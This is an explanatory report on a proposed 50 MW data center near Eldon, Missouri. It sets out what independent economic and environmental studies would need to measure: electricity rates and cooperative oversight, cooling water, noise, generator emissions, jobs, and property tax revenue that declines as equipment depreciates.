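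Refusing a tax discount has no effect on a developer who never asks for one, and Trent Overhue did not request one for his small data center in Webster County. Developers of large projects have a strong reason to negotiate because their equipment is so expensive. By the county's figures, even Amazon's smallest campus would owe nearly $13 million a year in personal property tax without an agreement.

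A county may not have the final say on the discount either. Cities can issue Chapter 100 bonds too, and according to Moberly's plan, the law lets them finance projects outside their own limits. If the Pettis County commissioners refused to sign an agreement, a developer could ask Sedalia or a smaller city to issue the bonds instead. The city would have to notify the county at least 20 days before approving the plan, so the commissioners would have time to object, but they might not be able to stop it.

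## What an economic and an environmental study would have to measure: the Miller County proposal

Kratos Data Centers has not asked Miller County for a property tax discount, so the commissioners have no tax deal to refuse. The company wants to build near Eldon, a small city about 40 miles southeast of Sedalia. The county has about 25,000 residents and no zoning. At a commission meeting on November 18, 2026, residents asked about a moratorium that would last until independent studies were finished. A month earlier, Shiner had reported nearly the same condition for Pettis County's moratorium.

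The residents' other questions are a good outline for the studies Pettis County says it needs. Because the Eldon proposal has a stated size, location and water limit, it shows which questions a consultant could answer from public figures and which depend on information only the company or its utility has.

### The proposal and the residents' questions

Kratos's chief executive, Zander Steele, contacted the Eldon Development Corporation in late September about possible sites. Kratos builds data centers of 20 to 50 MW and first inquired about 50 acres. The proposed site is northwest of Eldon, between two electrical substations. The Lake Sun's *Data center proposed near Eldon* (2026) reported that the data center would need 50 MW of electricity and at most 10,000 gallons of water a day.

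Nearly all the public information comes from Steele or from Matt Davis, the development corporation's president, whose job is to attract business to Eldon. His written answers to residents' common questions are promotional, but many are specific enough to check.

Carol Newton, an Eldon resident, spoke for the group at the November meeting. The commissioners told her that nobody at the county had signed a nondisclosure agreement and that nobody was negotiating for the county. They also said there had been no independent analysis of the costs to taxpayers and no studies of private wells, livestock, property values or roads. They referred questions about water to the Missouri Department of Natural Resources.

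Presiding Commissioner Kevin Cardwell said the county's attorney had called the moratorium an unwinnable fight and "a guaranteed lawsuit." The commissioners agreed to require independent studies of electricity, water and noise, paid for by the developer, before any permits. But they were unsure who would start them, and they may have no permits to withhold, because Cardwell said Kratos does not need the commission's approval to build, according to The Lake Sun's *Miller County Commission fields questions about proposed data center* (2026).

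If Pettis County has no zoning either, its commissioners took the legal risk that Miller County's attorney advised against. They may have received different advice, or decided that the delay was worth the risk of a lawsuit.

### How much electricity 50 megawatts is

A data center that drew 50 MW continuously for a year would use 438,000 megawatt-hours. The average American household used about 10,800 kilowatt-hours in 2022, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, so the data center would use as much electricity as about 40,600 homes. Data centers rarely run at full capacity all year. At 80% of capacity, it would use about 350,000 megawatt-hours, as much as 32,500 homes, and at 60%, about 263,000 megawatt-hours, as much as 24,400 homes. Even the lowest estimate is more than double the number of households in Miller County.

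Other comparisons give much smaller numbers. *Data Centers* (Roe, 2025), a memo to the St. Louis planning commission, cites an estimate that 100 MW would meet the needs of about 18,000 homes. By that estimate, the Eldon project would use as much power as about 9,000 homes. The estimate allows more than five kilowatts per home, so it probably counts what homes draw on a very hot afternoon, when air conditioners are running.

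Yearly electricity use determines how much fuel power plants burn, while peak demand determines how many plants, lines and substations utilities need, because they have to build for the hours when demand is highest. A data center runs during those hours too, unless its contract requires it to cut back. A study therefore needs the company's expected load for each month and hour, and information from the utility about what else is happening on the system at those times.

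### Missouri's rules for very large customers

Utilities recover the cost of plants and lines from their customers over decades. A large new customer can lower everyone else's bills by sharing the cost of existing equipment, or raise them if the utility has to build new equipment and the customer's payments do not cover it. In the worst case, a data center closes after five years and other customers have to pay for a plant built to serve it for thirty years.

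Missouri tried to prevent this with Senate Bill 4, which became law in 2025. It applies to investor-owned electric companies, whose rates the Missouri Public Service Commission regulates. Companies with more than 250,000 customers must write special rates for any customer likely to have a peak demand of 100 MW or more. For smaller companies, the threshold is 50 MW. According to the text published by CounselStack, the rates should make these customers pay a representative share of the cost of serving them and keep "unjust or unreasonable costs" out of other customers' bills. The commission may also order special rates for smaller loads.

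Two big utilities, Evergy and Ameren Missouri, went further than the law required by setting their thresholds at 75 MW. According to the Missouri Public Service Commission's *PSC Approves Evergy Large Load Power Service Plan with Customer Protections* (2025), a large customer must sign up for at least 12 years, plus up to five years at the start to build up to its full load. It must also put up collateral equal to two years of minimum bills and pay a fee if it leaves early. The commission's *PSC Approves Ameren Missouri Large Load Power Rate Plan with Customer Protections* (2025) adds that Ameren will return part of any excess revenue from these customers to its other customers.

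The minimum bill is the most important protection. The Missouri Public Service Commission's *Utility Tariffs for Large Load Customers in Missouri* lists its demand charge as 80%, which in the matching Kansas plan means 80% of the capacity a customer has contracted for. A company that reserved 100 MW and used only 40 MW would still pay the demand charge on 80 MW, so it could not order far more capacity than it needed and leave others to pay for it.

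The Public Service Commission's staff was one of two groups that did not support Evergy's plan, KCUR reported. A brief filed on November 5, 2025, presumably by the staff, argued that the deal would "subsidize" big users and overstated how well it protected existing customers. Google called that position "alarmist," according to Axios' *Kansas passes new energy rules for data centers, other big consumers* (2025). The commissioners approved the plan eight days after the brief was filed, and the tariffs took effect in March 2026.

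### Why the rules do not cover the Eldon project

At 50 MW, the Eldon data center would be too small for Evergy's or Ameren's large-customer rates. The Missouri Coalition for the Environment, an advocacy group, has warned that developers could stay below the thresholds by building several smaller facilities (Harris, 2026, *Liberty Utilities submits large-load plan*). Kratos specializes in small data centers, so it may not intend to avoid the rates, but every project in its usual range would be too small for them at both utilities.

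Senate Bill 4 would not cover a data center on the site near Eldon, even one of 500 MW, because the site gets its power from Central Electric Power Cooperative. Customers own rural electric cooperatives, and the Public Service Commission has no authority over a cooperative's rates, according to LegalFix's *Section 394.160*. The Missouri Governor's Office's *Data Centers in Missouri* says the law prevents "any companies" from passing costs on to communities, but the statute is narrower than that.

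Cooperative members have to rely on their own boards. Central Missouri's cooperatives are part of a system in which 51 local cooperatives own six transmission cooperatives, which own Associated Electric Cooperative, the wholesale supplier (CoBank's *Reliability first*). Central Electric is one of the six. If Associated built a power plant for new data centers and their payments fell short, members far from Eldon could have to share the cost.

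Cooperative boards can write their own protections. Hoosier Energy's *Data centers affordability in focus at annual meeting* describes an Indiana cooperative's policy that data centers with loads above 50 MW pay the full cost of serving them. The policy would not cover a project of exactly 50 MW. State oversight is also possible. Kentucky regulators ruled in October 2025 on a cooperative's proposed rate for data centers, according to EPIC's *Data Centers in Kentucky* (2026), a University of Kentucky report.

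Steele has promised to fund all the electrical upgrades the project needs, and Davis wrote that the developer is contractually liable for them. Davis also wrote that utilities and "regional grid operators" had already completed assessments showing enough capacity. A consultant should ask for the contract and the assessments. Davis's account is a little surprising, because Kratos had been in touch for less than two months, and Associated operates outside the regional transmission organizations that run much of the American grid. Davis may have mentioned regional operators because Ameren has a substation nearby. Even a complete assessment of the local connection might not show how much it will cost to generate the extra power.

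In Pettis County, the rules would depend on which utility serves the site. Evergy serves Sedalia, and Central Missouri Electric Cooperative serves much of the countryside. The cooperative gets its power through Central Electric, the same supplier as in Eldon. A 100 MW data center on Evergy's system would have to accept the 12-year contract and the minimum bill. On the cooperative's system, its obligations would depend on what the cooperatives negotiated. The commissioners could ask both utilities now how much spare capacity they have and what a large customer would have to sign.

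They should also ask Evergy about discounts. For a new load of 50 MW or more, the Public Service Commission can approve a special rate not based on the cost of service if the project would not go ahead without it (LegalFix's *Section 393.355*). The same law covers steel mills, and Nucor's mill in Sedalia received a special rate in 2019. A data center too small for Evergy's large-customer plan might therefore be large enough to request a discount.

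### What researchers have found about electric bills

Studies of data centers and household bills seem to disagree, partly because they measure different things. Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School reviewed nearly 50 regulatory cases for a 2025 paper, *Extracting Profits from the Public*. They argued that because utilities profit from building infrastructure, utilities have an incentive to attract data centers with low rates and recover the difference from other customers. Roe cited the paper but did not know whether any such deal was affecting St. Louis. The paper is good evidence of how costs can shift, but it does not estimate how much an average household pays as a result, and it contains little about cooperatives.

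A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, compared electricity prices across states from 2019 to 2024. Prices tended to rise less in states where electricity use grew faster. A 10% increase in use was associated with average prices about half a cent per kilowatt-hour lower, probably because utilities spread fixed costs over more sales.

That result is encouraging, but an average price can fall without any household paying less. Large customers usually pay lower rates, so adding more of them lowers the average. Many utilities also had spare capacity during those years, but the next data center may need a new power plant built at today's construction prices.

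In December 2024, the Virginia legislature's research agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), reported that existing rates divided costs fairly between data centers and other customers. But it also projected that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation. Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, so those figures should not be applied to Eldon. The more useful lesson is that fair rates may not protect households if demand makes power scarcer for everyone.

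Missouri may be approaching that situation. In its latest 20-year plan, Ameren says it expects demand to grow mainly because of data centers (Grumke, 2026, *Data centers drive huge power plant buildout in Ameren Missouri 20-year plan*). Jennifer McBroom, who runs a cooperative in southwest Missouri, said that much of the infrastructure in some areas would need upgrading to support data centers (Cassville Democrat, 2026, *Data centers on horizon?*).

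Data centers account for only part of the cost, because utilities would have to replace much of their transmission equipment anyway. Schleis (2026), in *Missouri power grid faces costly upgrades*, described a federal report that found most of the country's transmission equipment dates from the 1960s and 1970s and is nearing the end of its life. To estimate what one data center adds to bills, a consultant has to compare the utility's spending plans with and without the data center, and only the utility can easily produce both.

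A 50 MW data center would probably have a small effect on bills across a system as large as Associated's. Ten such projects could have a large effect, but a county study that looked at each one separately might find almost no effect each time.

### Cooling and water

Ten thousand gallons a day, or 3.65 million gallons a year, is about as much as 33 households use at 300 gallons a day each. It is a tenth of the daily amount requested for the much larger project near Maryville. If the figure is right, water is unlikely to be the main problem near Eldon.

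The data center's water use depends on its cooling system. Davis describes a closed loop, but the system still has to release the heat that the water picks up from the servers. Large fans can blow outside air over the pipes, which uses almost no water but more electricity. A cooling tower can instead evaporate water, which is efficient but consumes water constantly. A data center can have a closed loop inside the building and a cooling tower outside it.

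A rough calculation shows that Kratos must be planning to cool the Eldon project almost entirely with fans, even in August. At full load, the project would have to get rid of about 1.2 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours, so removing all the heat that way would take about 480,000 gallons a day. The 10,000 gallons a day Kratos mentions could remove only about 2% of it.

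This is feasible. The Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Edged Data Centers opens new data center in Kansas City* describes a 26 MW data center that uses no water for cooling. But that depends on the design, and a later owner could want a different one. Roe's memo gave 20 to 30 million gallons a year for a 15 MW data center, a figure from a water treatment company. Scaled up to 50 MW, that would be 67 to 100 million gallons a year, at least 18 times Kratos's maximum. A county that wanted to rely on Kratos's maximum would need a contract that sets it as a limit and requires a meter.

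Newton also asked where the water would come from, which the published figures do not show. If the city of Eldon supplies it, a study would compare the request with the capacity of the city's wells and treatment works during a drought. If Kratos drills its own well, a hydrologist would need to know its depth and location, test how far pumping lowers the water table, and compare the result with neighbors' wells.

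The Department of Natural Resources would answer only part of this. Missouri requires anyone able to withdraw 100,000 gallons a day to register and report their use, but registration is not a permit the state can refuse. Kratos's stated use is well below that level. The department has more power over wastewater. Water drained from a cooling system can carry dissolved solids and treatment chemicals, as the Kansas Department of Commerce acknowledges in a fact sheet that mostly defends data centers. A company generally needs a state permit to discharge that water into a stream, and it would also need a stormwater permit to clear a site this large.

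### Noise

A design that saves water by using fans can be harder on the neighbors because fans make noise. Kratos promises less than 60 decibels of continuous noise at the property line. Davis compares that to a normal conversation three feet away, but the fans would run all night.

In 1974 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency identified an outdoor average of 55 decibels as low enough to prevent annoyance. That average counts nighttime noise as 10 decibels louder than it is, so constant noise at Kratos's 60-decibel limit would average about 66. People generally hear a 10-decibel increase as a doubling of loudness, so noise at the limit would seem roughly twice as loud as the EPA's level.

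Most homes are some distance from the property line, however, and in open country sound from a single source falls by about six decibels each time the distance doubles. Noise of 60 decibels at 300 feet would be about 48 at 1,200 feet. That might go unnoticed beside a highway, but it would be easy to hear on a quiet farm at night.

A noise study would start by measuring current noise at several nearby houses at different hours. It would then model the noise from the specific fans to be installed, accounting for their positions and the shape of the land. Low-frequency hum needs separate attention because the usual decibel scale gives it little weight and it passes through walls easily. JLARC found that noise from data centers in Virginia was not loud enough to damage hearing, but that constant noise affected the well-being of some people living nearby.

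The Miller County commissioners suggested that the Department of Natural Resources might address noise, but it probably can't, because Missouri has no general noise limit for the department to enforce. In a county without zoning, the 60-decibel promise may be unenforceable unless Kratos signs an agreement. A county study of noise would add more to what the state already does than a study of any other environmental effect.

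### Backup generators

A data center needs backup generators in case the grid fails. Kratos has not published how many it would install or what fuel they would use, but Davis mentions stored fuel with secondary containment, which suggests diesel. He says the company would limit routine tests to daytime hours on weekdays.

Diesel engines emit fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. The federal limit common for large emergency engines is 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons, combined, per kilowatt-hour. If the generators could supply the full 50 MW and emitted at that limit, running them all at once would release about 700 pounds of these pollutants an hour. Federal rules allow up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance, which would release about 35 tons at that rate. Actual emissions would usually be much lower, because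 operators seldom test every engine at full power for that long, but the rules don't limit running hours during a real emergency.

The Department of Natural Resources regulates these emissions, so a county study does not need to repeat its work. The study could check the assumed operating hours, the exhaust controls and the distance to the nearest house in the company's permit application. It should also examine whether the company might run the engines when power is expensive or when the utility wants it to use less electricity from the grid, since this would mean more hours than assumed for an emergency permit. Roe warned in the memo that some data centers elsewhere had come to rely on generators regularly.

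### Jobs during construction and afterward

Steele expects hundreds of workers on the site for 8 to 12 months, then 25 to 30 permanent employees earning more than $75,000 on average. The number of permanent jobs is plausible. Roe estimated about 30 jobs for a 100,000-square-foot data center with ten people on each shift, and JLARC found about 50 at a typical 250,000-square-foot building in Virginia.

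Thirty jobs at $75,000 would be a payroll of about $2.3 million a year, a real benefit to a county of 25,000 people. But Kratos plans to spend about $1 billion on computing equipment, or at least $33 million per job. JLARC found that most of the economic benefit in Virginia came during construction, so a study should report construction and operation separately. Adding one year of construction work to twenty years of operation and calling the total "jobs created" would make the benefit look much larger than it is.

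The economic study also needs to estimate how many workers would already live in the county. An electrician from Kansas City might rent a room in Eldon and eat there for ten months but spend most of the paycheck at home. Economists often multiply the number of direct jobs by some factor to estimate how many other jobs depend on them. The Kansas fact sheet mentions several additional jobs for each direct one. Such figures need scrutiny in a small county because many of the suppliers are elsewhere.

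### Gross tax revenue and net tax revenue

Davis projects that the Eldon School District would receive $22.4 million in property tax over the first five years. His figures for the eight local taxing bodies add up to $29.7 million, slightly less than his stated total of more than $30 million. He may have left out a few small districts.

The five-year total doesn't show how quickly the yearly tax revenue would fall. Applying Missouri's depreciation schedule for computers to $1 billion of equipment gives the same school figure as Davis's if the district's tax rate is about $3.04 per $100 of assessed value.

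| Year | Share of cost the county taxes | Assessed value | School revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | $283 million | $8.6 million |
| 2 | 59.5% | $198 million | $6.0 million |
| 3 | 41.65% | $139 million | $4.2 million |
| 4 | 24.99% | $83 million | $2.5 million |
| 5 | 10% | $33 million | $1.0 million |

The district would be unwise to hire permanent teachers based on the first year's revenue. Davis assumes that Kratos replaces all its equipment in year six, which would start the cycle again. Revenue would stay near $1 million if the company kept the old servers, and would disappear if it closed. The first-year figure also assumes that Kratos installs all $1 billion of equipment at once, although data centers often install equipment gradually.

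Newton asked why the schools would gain most while the county paid for roads and law enforcement. The projection supports her concern. The county's only property tax, for roads and bridges, would bring in about $1.1 million over five years, or $220,000 a year. The commissioners said everything else the county collects is sales tax, and Missouri exempts qualifying data centers from that.

Missouri's sales tax exemption for data centers covers construction materials and equipment for up to 15 years. A company has to apply for it, according to the Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Data Center Sales Tax Exemption*. At the state's 4.225% rate, the tax on $1 billion of equipment would be about $42 million, more than all the local property tax in Davis's five-year projection. The state loses that money only if Kratos would have built in Missouri without the exemption, and the same condition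 applies to Chapter 100 discounts. Davis said the company has requested no property tax abatement, but it could still receive public help through the sales tax exemption.

To calculate net revenue, a consultant would subtract the cost of road repairs, emergency services and any extra staff, and check whether the new revenue would reduce state aid to the schools. Miller County residents said a large increase in assessed value could also move the county from third class to second class, which would require it to hire a full-time auditor. County Assessor Joe Cochran doubted this would happen, because the county would have to hold the higher valuation for five years. He is probably right, since the table shows about 88% of the added value gone by the fifth year.

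Promoters often point to much larger gains elsewhere. The Kansas fact sheet cites $663 million in data center tax revenue in 2022 for Loudoun County, Virginia. Loudoun has by far the most data centers of any American county, so its revenue is a poor guide to what one 50 MW building would bring to Eldon.

### What a study can do without a project

Pettis County may have no project to study, but a consultant could still start by measuring conditions that will be harder to establish once construction begins, such as water levels in wells, noise at night and the state of the roads. The consultant could also list the tax rates in each school district, ask Evergy and the cooperative about spare capacity, and map which sites have enough power. The environmental study would help the commissioners write rules, and neighbors could later use its measurements to prove that a data center had changed local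 conditions.

Such a study couldn't show whether a data center would raise electric bills, dry up wells or pay for itself, because the effects depend on the project. A 20 MW building cooled by fans would affect the county very differently from a 600 MW campus with its own gas plant. Even with the load and the site settled, the results depend on contracts that determine who pays for a substation if the company leaves, how much water the company may use, and whether it gets a tax discount. A consultant can calculate results for a small, a medium and a large data center, but should not average them into a single estimate for Pettis County.

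The Missouri Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1750*, introduced in 2026, is a partial template. It would have required a developer to study cooling, power, local water availability and possible shortages before construction, repeat the study afterward, publish both and pay to fix any problems. It also would have set limits of 50 decibels by day and 45 at night, though the text oddly applies them to "harmonic distortion," an electrical problem. The bill would have lowered the threshold for special electric rates at large utilities to 50 MW. Harris still described the threshold as 100 MW in late September, so the bill probably did not become law. The required studies would not have covered tax revenue or jobs, which an economic study would have to include.

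The bill would have made the developer pay for the studies, and Newton wanted the same in Miller County. That is fair to taxpayers, but a company that hires the consultant can also choose the questions, as residents near Maryville suspected when a sound study left out the gas plant. It would be better for the county to select the consultant and charge the company. Without a developer to charge, Pettis County would have to use its own budget or find a grant. The University of Missouri Extension office, which already reports to the commissioners every quarter, might be able to help with the economic part.

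The work could take a few months or more than a year. JLARC needed about a year for its statewide study, with professional staff and outside consultants. The St. Louis planning commission made data center zoning a priority in April 2025, and five months later Roe said the staff's research was still very much in progress. A tax estimate for one proposed building should take weeks once the company supplies its equipment budget. A groundwater study takes longer because a hydrologist has to wait for both wet and dry seasons to see how wells behave in each.
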